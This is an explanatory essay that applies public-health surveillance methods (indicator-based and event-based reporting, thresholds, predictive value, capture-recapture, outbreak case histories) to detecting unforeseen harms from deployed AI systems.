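# Detecting unforeseen harms from deployed AI with structured metrics and open reporting

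## Indicator-based and event-based surveillance explained

Public health surveillance is the continuous collection and analysis of health information so that authorities can act on it. It takes two main forms. In indicator-based surveillance, a hospital laboratory might send the health department its number of confirmed influenza cases every week, and an epidemiologist compares the number with what is normal for the season. In event-based surveillance, a nurse might telephone the same department because three patients on one ward have an illness that nobody there can identify, and the weekly form has no place to record it.

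People who monitor AI systems after release face a similar difficulty. A company can count how often its chatbot writes something in a forbidden category, but a harm that nobody has described yet has no category to be counted in. Public health agencies have run indicator-based and event-based surveillance side by side for years and have measured, at least in places, what each one catches, misses and costs, so their experience is a sensible place to start.

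### What the two terms mean

The usual definitions come from the World Health Organization (WHO) guide *Early Warning Alert and Response in Emergencies* (2022), written for health workers in wars, floods and other crises. Indicator-based surveillance is the systematic collection and analysis of structured data on selected diseases, which clinics and other fixed sources report using standard case definitions, the written criteria for deciding whether a patient counts as a case. Event-based surveillance is the organised collection and assessment of mainly unstructured, ad hoc information about anything that may be an acute risk to health. *Event-based Surveillance*, a web page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), describes this material more plainly as "reports, stories, rumors, and other information".

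Event-based surveillance has to be organised. A ministry that pays someone to read the local papers every morning and has a procedure for stories about dead birds is doing event-based surveillance, while a health official who happens to read such a story in the newspaper is not.

WHO and CDC compare the two forms along similar lines:

| | Indicator-based | Event-based |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Clinics, hospitals, laboratories, sometimes trained community health workers | Potentially anyone: clinicians, teachers, village leaders, vets, journalists, callers to a hotline |
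| What arrives | Counts of cases, for 8 to 12 priority diseases in an emergency system | Descriptions of anything that might be a threat |
| When | Usually weekly, at once for the most dangerous diseases | At once, at any hour |
| Place in the course of an illness | After a patient has sought care, sometimes after a laboratory result | Sometimes before anyone has sought care |
| Credibility | Usually good, because reporters apply a case definition | Uncertain until somebody checks |
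| Follow-up work | Fewer false signals | Many false signals |

Credible numbers can arrive too late to be much use. *Electronic public health surveillance in developing settings* (Chretien and Lewis, 2008) describes a Lebanese system in which hospitals posted monthly counts of four diseases to the health ministry. When a count crossed its threshold, there was usually a real outbreak, but the alert often came weeks after the outbreak had begun.

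The distinction between the two forms is not sharp. WHO's *Early detection, assessment and response to acute public health events* (2014) pairs examples in which similar facts arrive by different routes. A central pharmacy's report that sales of anti-malarial drugs have exceeded their normal pattern is indicator-based information. It is event-based when a local pharmacist mentions to the health authority that the shop is running out of a drug it seldom sells. Information can also move from one form to the other over time. A health ministry may first hear about heat waves by chance, then arrange to receive temperature data regularly, then set a threshold for danger to health, at which point it has an indicator.

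### One report, from a village to a response

In one of WHO's worked examples, community health workers have instructions to report more than two unexplained deaths in one village in one week, so a worker who hears of three would report them.

The first step is collection. The health worker reports to a supervisor straight away with whatever details are available, such as the place, dates and symptoms. WHO prefers an incomplete report within hours to a full one that takes a week to compile.

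The next step is triage, the first sorting of reports into those to discard and those to investigate. The supervisor checks whether someone has already reported the event and whether it could be an acute threat to public health. If the three people died in a car crash, the supervisor records that and stops. If nobody knows why they died, the supervisor passes the report on.

Somebody then has to verify the report by calling the original source, asking other sources or travelling to the village. This step filters out hoaxes and misunderstandings. A report that may point to a harm is called a signal until it is verified, and an event afterwards.

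Under WHO's 2014 guide, the team should then make a first risk assessment within 48 hours of detecting the signal, covering the hazard, who may have been exposed, and the surroundings (water supply, vaccination, access to care). The team does not need a diagnosis at this point. Without a laboratory result, it lists possible causes based on the description of the event, the diseases common in the area, and local dangers such as chemical plants.

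If the assessment calls for action, the response too can begin before anyone has a name for the problem. Investigators look for the cause while other staff apply general measures, such as fixing an unsafe well.

WHO's 2022 guide reserves the word "signal" for reports that have passed triage, while *The practice of event-based surveillance* (2021), a primer for health officials, uses it for the raw report. The choice affects positive predictive value, the share of flagged signals that prove to be real events. Any system scores higher on this measure if it discards obviously worthless reports before counting. The wider definition includes those reports, so it better reflects the work involved.

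That labour can be enormous. The primer describes a pilot project that tried to detect even a single case of cholera by reporting "anyone who has three abundant liquid stools during the day". One district reported 1,500 signals in a year but found no cholera. Other projects have used a tighter rule, which requires severe dehydration or death from watery diarrhoea in someone aged five or over.

WHO also gives figures from an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where over two years teams logged 195,601 signals from clinics, communities and their own searches. They verified 30,728 as suspected cases, and 804 of those were confirmed or probable Ebola, about one in 240 of the original signals. After a cyclone in Fiji, an indicator-based system fed only by health workers raised 325 signals in a year, of which 286 were verified. It would be unfair to rank the two systems on these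 numbers, because the teams in Congo were trying to find every case of a known and lethal disease, and it was reasonable to make a few hundred fruitless visits for each one they found.

### One count, from a clinic to an alert

Indicator-based surveillance compares routine counts with a threshold. A clinic that reports malaria every week, for example, first needs a case definition, so that staff know whether to count every fever or only patients with a positive test. The system then needs a baseline, which is the number of cases that would normally occur. For confirmed malaria, one of WHO's suggested thresholds is the median for the same period over the past five years. In the guide's example, the threshold for the week is 32 cases and the facilities report 20, so the number goes into the database and nothing else happens. If the count had crossed the threshold, it would have become a signal,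 and staff would have verified it and assessed the risk as they did with the village deaths.

There are several ways to set the threshold. Where no history exists, as in a new refugee camp, planners choose a fixed number. The guide uses five cases of bloody diarrhoea in a week as an example, so a week with seven raises a signal. For measles or cholera the fixed number is one. Where a few weeks of data exist, planners can take a moving average, for instance twice the mean of the previous three weeks:

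threshold = 2 × (c₁ + c₂ + c₃) / 3

Here c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the three weekly counts. Counts of 4, 5 and 6 would give a threshold of 10. Clinics must also report zero cases, since otherwise a district with no cases looks the same as one where nobody filled in the form.

Indicator-based surveillance depends on a list of diseases chosen in advance. WHO limits the list to 8 to 12 diseases because a longer one overwhelms the staff who do the counting. A case of any other disease does not appear in the counts, however carefully the clinic keeps them, unless a clinician decides to report it by phone.

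WHO has given different advice for different settings on which form of surveillance should come first. In its 2014 guide, WHO advises national governments to strengthen their existing counts whenever possible and to use event-based surveillance for the gaps, such as remote regions and rare or emerging diseases. In its 2022 guide, it advises emergency teams to begin with a simple event-based network across health facilities, because they can set one up quickly. Both approaches seem right for their setting, since a country with working clinics gains a lot from improving its counts, while a camp where the clinics have collapsed can still set up a phone number for reports.

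### Why the 2005 Regulations moved beyond a list

International law once had the same gap as the clinic's form. Countries report dangerous outbreaks to WHO under the International Health Regulations. According to *International Health regulations*, a Maltese government page, these originally covered six diseases (cholera, plague, yellow fever, smallpox, relapsing fever and typhus), and over time the list shrank to the first three. Under such a list, a government had no duty to report a frightening new pneumonia such as severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). *Global Public Health Security*, a 2007 article on the revised rules, gives the rapid spread of SARS as one reason for the change, together with the threat of bioterrorism and new environmental dangers.

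*Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* (2006) explains that the regulations countries agreed in 2005 define disease as any illness or medical condition, regardless of source or origin, that does or could threaten human health. This definition can cover a chemical leak or an event that nobody understands. Countries must still report every case of smallpox, polio from the wild virus, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza. For anything else, WHO has countries consider whether the event has a serious effect on public health, is out of the ordinary, could well cross borders, or could well lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the country must notify WHO. According to CDC, countries have 48 hours to assess an event and then 24 hours to report it.

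None of the four questions requires a diagnosis, which is what makes the test usable for a disease that has just appeared.

Widening the duty to report would have achieved little if WHO had heard only what governments chose to tell it. *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2009) lists reasons why official reports lag, including fear for trade and tourism, slow clearance through several levels of government and general caution. The 2005 Regulations therefore authorise WHO to take an unofficial report to the country concerned and ask for verification. *Regional event-based surveillance in WHO's Western Pacific Region* describes how the practice grew there. In 2004, after SARS, the regional office had one officer scanning the media every day for what it then called rumours, and the new Regulations made this work more systematic.

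### Counting symptoms before anyone has a diagnosis

Syndromic surveillance counts broad groups of symptoms, which places it between counting cases of a named disease and taking reports on an open telephone line. "Influenza-like illness", for example, means fever with certain respiratory symptoms, whatever the cause. WHO's emergency definition of acute jaundice syndrome is sudden jaundice and severe illness with no known trigger, and the version for community volunteers is "A person with yellow eyes."

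Chretien and Lewis report that Malaysia's health ministry adopted this method because adding a new case definition quickly was still difficult, even after electronic reporting had sped up its notifiable disease reports. The ministry began to count six syndromes likely to include patients with an emerging disease. An unknown liver virus, for example, would show up in a count of patients with yellow eyes long before any laboratory had identified it.

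Using wider categories, such as fever and cough, lowers specificity, the share of non-events that a system correctly leaves unflagged, because many ordinary illnesses cause these symptoms. The method also still counts cases in categories fixed in advance. A new disease whose main symptom was memory loss would not change any of the totals in a system that tracks fever, jaundice and diarrhoea.

### The same division in AI monitoring

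AI companies already run something close to indicator-based surveillance. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) describe the usual arrangement in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, screen a model's inputs and outputs during use. Slower, more thorough classifiers re-examine the flagged conversations, and further monitors periodically check stored logs. The indicators include the share of conversations flagged, the number of incidents under fixed headings, and scores on standard tests called benchmarks, although companies often run benchmarks before release.

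Event-based sources include user complaints, press reports, staff observations and outside researchers' findings. Each is a signal until somebody checks it. Once a support team files every complaint under one of ten headings and charts the weekly totals, it has turned the complaints into an indicator, and any complaint that fits none of the ten goes under "other". Sidhu and colleagues point out that a whole classification scheme can quickly become outdated in this way. Categories based on AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

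A company could also adapt syndromic surveillance by counting broad signs of trouble, such as all complaints per million conversations or all users who report distress, without first deciding on a cause.

Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. These were service failures, which engineers know how to monitor and have good reason to. The figure cannot be applied to harms to users' health or finances, which may occur outside the company's systems and about which it may have no data.

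An AI incident, broadly, is an event in which an AI system is implicated in harm. Definitions differ on whether to include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes them. It covers "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts only events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system has led, directly or indirectly, to one of the harms it lists: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of human rights or of certain legal protections, or harm to property, communities or the environment.

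Suppose a hospital's AI tool recommends ten times the correct dose and a pharmacist catches the mistake. The case meets the Database's definition but not the OECD's. The Database's definition also includes the word "alleged", so an accusation can be enough. In surveillance terms, it admits signals, while the OECD's definition describes events. The looser wording seems better for catching unexpected harms, since early reports of an unfamiliar harm are seldom more than allegations, but it also brings in many cases that may prove unfounded.

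Neither wording specifies how to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure, or one model's harm spread over many people, counts as one incident or many. Until someone decides, a rise in the yearly total could mean more harm, more use of AI (the exposure, in epidemiological terms) or only that the same harm is being divided into more incidents.

### Three things "novel" can mean

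People call a harm novel for quite different reasons, and the reason affects which kind of surveillance has a chance of finding it.

A deployed AI system may cause a new kind of harm. For example, if a company changed the personality of a companion chatbot, some users might grieve as if for a friend. A reporting form built around fraud, injury and hate speech has no category for that grief.

An unforeseen harm may be a known harm with a new cause. Banks already count fraud, for example. If criminals start using AI to clone the voices of their victims' relatives, a bank's fraud total may rise and an analyst may well notice. But the analyst can't tell from the total that AI was involved until somebody adds a question about it to the fraud report form, and the person who thinks of that question has probably heard about a case.

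An unforeseen harm may also be a known harm in a place where nobody measured it. *The practice of event-based surveillance* covers this case when it refers to disease in a new area or population. For example, a company might test how often its model gives dangerous medical advice in English but never run the same test in Amharic.

Strictly speaking, a harm is novel if no metric, category or test for it existed when it began. Of these examples, only the harm to the grieving users clearly qualifies. A translation and some computing time would close the Amharic gap. The grieving users need a place to write in their own words and someone whose job is to read what they write.

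## What probability theory says about finding a harm without a category

A harm with no category can still be noticed if it raises a broader total, if someone flags it while looking for something else, or if enough people report it. Fairly simple probability gives a rough estimate of how well each route works and how many people the harm is likely to affect before anyone notices it.

### A count registers only what it includes

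Suppose that each week a company counts the conversations that meet its definition of fraud, and that in an ordinary week the count has a 1% chance of crossing the alert threshold by luck. If a new harm unrelated to fraud begins, it adds nothing to the count, so the chance of an alert is still 1%, however many people the harm affects.

A count can include a harm that has no category if it is broad enough, such as all deaths in a city or all complaints to a company. But broad counts vary a lot even without a new harm. If complaints arrive independently, a weekly total that averages B has a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about √B. A company that receives an average of 10,000 complaints a week should therefore expect swings of about 100 in either direction.

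*Automated, Laboratory-based System Using the Internet for Disease Outbreak Detection, the Netherlands* (Widdowson, Bosman and colleagues, 2003) describes a system that raised a signal when a count was more than 2.56 standard deviations above its expected value. Under that rule, the company's threshold would be 10,256 complaints a week, and a new harm that added 50 complaints a week would have about a 2% chance of setting off an alert in any week. If the same 50 complaints fell under a heading that normally receives 25, the standard deviation would be 5, so the rise would be 10 standard deviations and would almost certainly set off an alert. Real totals also vary with seasons and product launches, which would make the harm even harder to detect in the broad count.

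The Dutch team expected this difficulty with *Campylobacter*, a common gut bacterium that laboratories did not routinely sort into subtypes, because a cluster of cases would probably be smaller than the normal variation in the national total. They suggested testing smaller datasets, such as results from one group of regional laboratories. A company could also split its complaints by country or product version without knowing what it was looking for, which helps if the harm is concentrated in one of the groups.

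### Most flags are false when the harm is rare

A company could also check items one by one and flag any that look harmful. Whether this is practical depends on the positive predictive value, which follows from three other quantities.

Call the share of items that are real harms p (the prevalence), the sensitivity Se and the specificity Sp. Among N items, N × p are real, and the system flags Se × N × p of them. The remaining N × (1 − p) are harmless, and the system wrongly flags a share (1 − Sp) of those. Dividing the true flags by all the flags makes N cancel:

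PPV = (Se × p) / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p))

If a system with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.99 screens 100,000 items a week, 10 of which are real harms, it catches 9 of the 10. It also flags 1% of the 99,990 harmless items, or about 1,000. The positive predictive value is 9 in 1,009, or 0.9%. Checking every flag, at ten minutes each, would occupy four people full time.

Raising the specificity to 0.999 leaves 9 true flags but cuts the false ones to about 100, so the predictive value rises to 8%. Checking the flags then takes about 18 hours a week. Perfect sensitivity at the original specificity would have helped much less, giving 10 true flags and 1,000 false ones.

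When violations are rare, even a low error rate can make many of an AI labeller's flags false. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which 0.1% of items break a rule. If the labeller wrongly flags another 0.1% of items, about half of its flags are false. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested AI tools that check citations. When 2% of entries were bad, about 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 were false alarms (a predictive value of 4%).

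Both studies concern problems that somebody had already defined. When nobody has described the harm, the instruction to the classifier has to be vaguer, which will probably lower the classifier's specificity.

Flagging is still useful when its predictive value is low. In the example, the 1,009 flagged items contain nine real cases, while 1,009 items chosen at random would contain about 0.1 on average.

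### Searching for everything at once

Anyone who doesn't know which harm to expect will want to watch many outcomes, and each one is another opportunity for a false alarm. If each of m independent tests has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.99^m

The Dutch system presented 40 diagnoses on its website and collected results on more than 350 pathogens. If each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 33% with 40 tests and 97% with 350. The system also repeated its tests every day, over a 7-day and a 4-week window. Widdowson and colleagues warned that interpreting so many signals could become overwhelming and hide the real ones. To limit this work, the system ignored any 7-day total below three and any 4-week total below five, which made it somewhat less sensitive.

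The textbook remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false alarm rate by the number of tests. A company that tracks 1,000 complaint topics and will accept a 1% chance of any false alarm each week must run each test at a 0.001% false alarm rate. For a topic that averages 25 complaints, this raises the excess needed to trigger an alarm from roughly 12 complaints to roughly 21. Drug regulators face the same problem on a larger scale and use less crude methods, such as disproportionality statistics and tree-based scanning.

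All such corrections require knowing how many comparisons there were. An analyst who notices that five of a week's complaints mention lost sleep might instead have noticed five that mentioned headaches, divorces or missed flights. Every pattern that would have seemed striking counts as a comparison, and nobody can list them all. The safest course is to write down a definition of the pattern and then count the cases in later complaints, which is a single test with a known error rate. But if the harm is real, it continues while the analyst waits for those complaints.

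### How long it takes for three reports to arrive

An open channel avoids the need for a definition, but it depends on people choosing to use it. The standard model for such reports is a Poisson process, in which they arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate. The expected number of reports, λ, is a product:

λ = users × cases per user per month × share of cases reported × months

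Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, say that public counts of AI incidents combine the same three factors: exposure, the rate of harm per unit of exposure, and how likely people are to notice and report harm. Doubling any one of them doubles the expected count. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) separates the same three factors and notes that exposure is hard to measure.

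Suppose a chatbot has 50 million users and harms one in 100,000 of them each month in some new way, and that one affected person in 500 reports it. That makes 500 cases and one expected report a month. A single odd report is easy to dismiss, so suppose the company investigates once it has three. The chance of receiving at least three is:

P(3 or more) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2)

| Time since the harm began | People harmed | Expected reports | Chance of at least three |
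|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 500 | 1 | 8% |
| 3 months | 1,500 | 3 | 58% |
| 6 months | 3,000 | 6 | 94% |

There is also a 37% chance that nobody reports anything in the first month. If one affected person in 50 reported the harm, the company would expect ten reports a month, and the chance of at least three in the first month would be over 99%. Making it easier to report harms is therefore very valuable.

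A period without recorded incidents is weak evidence of safety. Abraham and colleagues studied 75 self-driving car incidents from a public database that covered 128 months, and 57% of those months had no incidents. If incidents occurred independently and at random at the same average rate (a Poisson process), about 56% of months would have none. They describe a category of harm with no recorded incidents as "absence of evidence", since the gap may only reflect poor detection.

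The model assumes that somebody recognises the three reports as accounts of the same thing. If staff recognise only half of the reports of a harm and file the rest under "other", the expected number over three months falls from 3 to 1.5, and the chance of reaching three drops from 58% to 19%. The model also assumes that reports are independent, but a news story can prompt dozens of people to write in the same week.

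Three reports are also stronger evidence for rare harms than for common ones. *Detecting associations between behavioral addictions and dopamine agonists*, a study of reports about drugs for conditions such as Parkinson's disease, notes that researchers first proposed the three-report minimum for reactions with very low background rates, such as a severe skin reaction with a background risk of 0.00012%. The study's figure for pathological gambling is 1.1%. At that rate, 550,000 of 50 million chatbot users would have a gambling problem regardless of what the chatbot did. If one in 100,000 of them blamed the chatbot, the company would receive five or six reports of a harm the chatbot had not caused.

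### How large an outbreak must be before a hospital sees it

Surveillance teams seldom know what share of cases reaches them. Nikolay, Salje and colleagues (2017) measured this share in *Evaluating Hospital-Based Surveillance for Outbreak Detection in Bangladesh*. Field teams asked about past illness at village mosques, markets and tea stalls, went house to house in towns, and found out whether each patient had gone to a surveillance hospital. Only 76 of 426 people with severe neurological disease had gone to one, as had 234 of 1,630 people who died of respiratory infections.

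If each case has a probability p of reaching the hospital, independently of the others, the chance that the hospital sees at least one case from an outbreak of s cases is:

1 − (1 − p)^s

At 10 km from a hospital, p was 26% for the neurological disease. An outbreak of three cases therefore had about a 60% chance of sending at least one patient to the hospital, and eight cases were enough for 90%. Detection became less likely with distance, and much more quickly for the respiratory deaths. The study also worked out the size an outbreak must reach for a 90% chance of detection if the authorities respond only after the hospital has seen one, two or five cases:

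| Cases the hospital must see | Neurological, 10 km away | Neurological, 30 km away | Respiratory, 10 km away | Respiratory, 30 km away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 30 |
| 2 | 14 | 19 | 20 | 51 |
| 5 | 28 | 36 | 39 | 97 |

About 68% of Bangladeshis lived more than 30 km from a surveillance hospital. The figures are also a best case, because they hold only if the hospital recognises, confirms and reports every patient who arrives.

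The same formula applies to the chatbot. If one in every 500 affected people files a report, a harm must reach about 1,150 people before there is a 90% chance of at least one report, and about 2,700 before there is a 90% chance of at least three.

### What a second channel adds

If two channels have sensitivities s₁ and s₂ and miss cases independently, the chance that both miss a given case is (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂). Their combined sensitivity is then:

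1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)

Two channels that each catch 30% of cases would together catch 51% if they were independent. But suppose half of a chatbot's users read English, and both channels are in English. Each catches 60% of the harms to English readers and none of the harms to other users, which is still 30% overall. If the channels are independent among English readers, together they catch 84% of the harms to that group, or 42% of the total. Adding more English channels could never raise the total above 50%.

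Real channels overlap in this way. *Evaluation of Epidemic Intelligence Systems* (Barboza, Vaillant and colleagues, 2013) tested six systems that scan the internet for signs of disease against 29 officially confirmed bird flu events. Each system found between 31% and 38% of the events before the official announcement. If their misses had been independent, the six together would have found about 93%. They found 72%, which is still nearly twice what the best single system found. Combining the systems also accumulates their false signals, and the pooled predictive value was only 3%.

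In the Bangladesh study, including the other hospitals that patients visited would have made smaller outbreaks easier to detect. For a 90% chance of detection anywhere within 40 km, an outbreak would have needed 4 neurological cases instead of 13, or 8 respiratory cases instead of 47. But those hospitals drew much the same kinds of patients, so Nikolay and colleagues concluded that adding them would not improve detection among the poorest. To improve that, the system would have had to include village doctors, traditional healers and drug sellers. A company choosing a second channel should probably give more weight to who uses it than to how many reports it brings in.

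### Estimating what both channels missed

The overlap between two channels can also give an estimate of how much both of them missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology, as *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains. Biologists catch and tag some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. If a fifth of the second group have tags, the first catch probably took about a fifth of the population. With two lists of n₁ and n₂ cases and m cases on both, the estimated total is:

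N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

*Hepatitis A surveillance* applied the method to two lists in Catalonia. Doctors' statutory reports contained 547 cases, laboratory reports contained 216, and 105 cases were on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 1,125. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* sets out a small correction, which adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result. The corrected total is 1,121, which is the published estimate. The two lists together held 658 different cases, so 463 were apparently on neither.

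This formula also assumes that the channels are independent. Suppose there are 1,000 harms and each of two channels catches 300. If the channels are independent, about 90 harms will appear in both, and the formula correctly gives about 1,000. If both tend to catch the same conspicuous harms and share 200, it gives 450, less than half the true number. Channels can easily overlap in this way. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a Norwegian study, gives the example of a death at work. When the police and labour inspectors hear of it, the examining doctor probably does too, so the death enters several registers.

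Channels that tend to catch different people make the estimate too high. In *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity*, one pair of sources gave an estimate of 958 breast cancer cases, while the other two pairs gave 814 and 766. Patients in one source of the first pair were less likely than others to appear in the other source. Merging those two sources brought the estimate to about 803.

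They could find the problem because they had a third source. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three for this reason. With only two, a check for independence can be circular. The Catalan study reported an odds ratio of 0.99 between its lists, where 1 means independence, and took this as support for independence. But one of the four numbers used to calculate that ratio is the 463 unseen cases, an estimate that already assumes independence, so the ratio was bound to come out close to 1.

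More sources help only if they are independent enough. Fanelli, Awada and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity of an international notification system for wildlife diseases*, estimated what share of outbreaks of tularaemia, a disease of hares and rabbits, reached the official international system. They first compared that system with two outbreak-monitoring services, ProMED and a WHO platform, and estimated 90%. The events on those two services matched perfectly, which is unsurprising because the WHO platform scans ProMED. Adding scientific papers, a less dependent source, lowered the estimate to 70%. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) notes that if the lists being compared are irreparably dependent, the data cannot identify the total.

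A more basic limit is that capture-recapture cannot reveal a kind of harm that nobody records, because a case that no list has any chance of recording contributes nothing to n₁, n₂ or m. It can only estimate how many more cases there are of a harm that people already record.

### Why nobody can measure sensitivity to undiscovered harms

Sensitivity is the fraction of real events that a system detects, and for harms that nobody has found, the number of real events is unknown. Widdowson and colleagues designed the Dutch system to catch outbreaks that other methods missed, so they concluded that its absolute sensitivity would be "impossible to calculate". Specificity can also be underestimated, because if an algorithm flags an old outbreak that nobody else noticed, a later evaluation will classify the flag as false.

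Published detection rates therefore cover only outbreaks that somebody found. *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention*, a review of outbreak detection systems, reports a pooled detection rate of 91%, but that is a percentage of the outbreaks selected for evaluation in each study.

We can estimate the chance that the next report will describe a kind of problem nobody has reported yet by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of reports. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If 2,000 complaints include 60 kinds that appear only once, the estimate is 3%. The reasoning is that if someone removed one complaint at random, there would be a 3% chance that no other complaint of its kind remained.

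Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, recommend the estimate to software developers as a cautious upper bound, but it is cautious only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate was at or above the true value in 53% of runs. It also requires the reports to be a fair sample of what users encounter, and complaints seldom are.

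*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) offers a firmer bound. A developer who keeps testing until the estimate seems low enough may stop when it is low only by chance, and repeated checks make this more likely, just as searching over many outcomes makes a chance finding more likely. The paper's bound holds across all steps together with a chosen probability, such as 95%, so the developer can check as often as necessary. In experiments with records of real coding sessions, it took about 3,000 sessions on average to establish that fewer than one further session in ten would contain a new kind of failure.

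Someone or something must still recognise each failure. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) splits the problem into sample size and audit sensitivity. The OpenAI team took real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. They set their threshold for detecting a new kind at about 0.003% of traffic, or one conversation in 33,000. By the outbreak formula, they would need about 100,000 conversations for a 95% chance of sampling at least one example at that rate. An auditor who recognises only one example in ten would need about a million for the same chance of recognising one, and an auditor who doesn't see the behaviour as a problem at all would miss it in a sample of any size.

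The harm in the chatbot example, which affected one user in 100,000 a month, would be rarer than that threshold even if each user had only one conversation. The probability of a new failure also does not indicate how bad it would be. Li and colleagues note that when an event too rare to appear in any sample could do unlimited damage, sampling cannot put an upper limit on the expected damage.

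## Case histories of how new diseases were first noticed

Nobody can measure how well a system finds harms that remain undiscovered, so much of what epidemiologists know about noticing new diseases comes from working out who discovered past outbreaks.

### Who raises the alarm

*Detection of infectious disease outbreaks in twenty-two fragile states, 2000-2010* (Bruckner and Checchi, 2011) reviewed published accounts of outbreaks in countries such as Somalia, Haiti and Afghanistan, where war or weak government makes routine counting of cases difficult. It found 38 outbreaks and identified how the alarm was first raised in 35 of them.

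| How the alarm began | Outbreaks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Someone noticed a rise in the routine data | 10 | Malaria in Burundi, measles in Kinshasa |
| A health worker raised an alert within the surveillance system | 10 | Ebola in southern Sudan, yellow fever in Liberia |
| The alert came from outside the surveillance system | 15 | Marburg virus in Angola, scurvy in Afghanistan |

According to the review, existing surveillance systems detected 20 of the 35 outbreaks. Routine counts gave the first sign in only ten of those 20. In the other ten, the first sign was a health worker's alert, which is closer to event-based surveillance.

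The ten outbreaks that showed up in the data were all of well-known infections: cholera, malaria, meningitis, measles, hepatitis E, dysentery and kala-azar, a parasitic disease spread by sandflies. The Ebola, Marburg, monkeypox and West Nile outbreaks were all noticed because somebody reported them.

Some of those people had no role in surveillance. A United Nations radio operator reported malaria in a mountain province of Afghanistan, and the Korean embassy in Myanmar reported a parasitic disease among Korean immigrants. In the Republic of the Congo, a physician who had spent three weeks treating patients with pox-like sores, which turned out to be monkeypox, sent photographs to colleagues at a city hospital.

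Detection was slow by every route, with a median delay of 29 days from onset in the 16 outbreaks with usable dates. Informal reports appeared to take longest, but several came from places where any route would have been slow, such as an Afghan district cut off by winter. Some of the shortest delays, 7 and 11 days, were for malaria outbreaks that the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières spotted in clinic numbers. Frequent counting can work very well for a disease that is already on the reporting form.

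A much larger set of cases comes from CDC, whose field epidemiologists investigate outbreaks when a state or another country asks for help. In *Planning against Biological Terrorism*, Ashford, Kaiser and colleagues (2003) reviewed trip reports from 1,099 investigations between 1988 and 1999. Clinicians and hospital infection control staff had first reported 36.3% of the outbreaks, and health departments 30.5%. Existing surveillance systems had first detected 5.0%.

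That last figure probably underestimates what routine counts find. The trip reports often didn't record whether a health department had heard from a doctor or noticed a rise in its own data, and for 11.2% of the outbreaks the source was missing or unclear. CDC's files also leave out any outbreak that a local department found in its weekly numbers and dealt with alone. Dato, Wagner and Fapohunda (2004), in *How Outbreaks of Infectious Disease Are Detected*, looked at a convenience sample of US outbreaks and described a loose network of organisations in which clinicians and local health agencies collect most of the first-hand information.

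Officials can also notice an outbreak long before they understand its cause. In 1984, salmonella sickened 751 people in Oregon, and local officials identified the problem six days after the first case. It took years to establish that members of a religious group had deliberately contaminated restaurant salad bars. The count of salmonella cases was enough to detect the outbreak but could not show who had caused it.

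### What the figure about informal sources counts

Writers on surveillance often say that WHO first hears of most outbreaks from informal sources. *Bringing together emerging and endemic zoonoses surveillance*, for example, says that unofficial reports prompted most of WHO's recent outbreak investigations. The claim goes back at least to *Rumors of disease in the global village* (Grein, Kamara and colleagues, 2000), which described WHO's new system for verifying outbreak reports. Over two years, WHO circulated 246 reports to health officials around the world. In 71% of cases, it had first heard from the media, an email discussion group, a charity or another unofficial source.

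The Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) is a Canadian government system that scans the world's news for signs of disease. According to *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance*, this one source was the first to pick up 56% of the outbreaks WHO verified between 1998 and 2001. Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues (2012), in *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications*, cite a figure of 65% from Heymann and Rodier's *Hot spots in a wired world* (2001), but found only 39% themselves. *Comparing timeliness, content, and disease severity*, which covers the second half of 2012, reports 70%.

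The counts differ partly because "first" means different things in them:

| Source | What it covers | Informal sources first | Meaning of "first" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grein and colleagues | 246 reports, 1997–1999 | 71% | First to reach WHO's verification team |
| *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports* | 578 outbreaks, 1998–2001 | 56% (GPHIN alone) | First to pick up an outbreak that WHO later verified |
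| Mondor and colleagues | 266 outbreaks, 1996–2009 | 39% | First to tell the public |
| *Comparing timeliness, content, and disease severity* | 111 outbreaks, 2012 | 70% | Earlier of the first formal and first informal reports |

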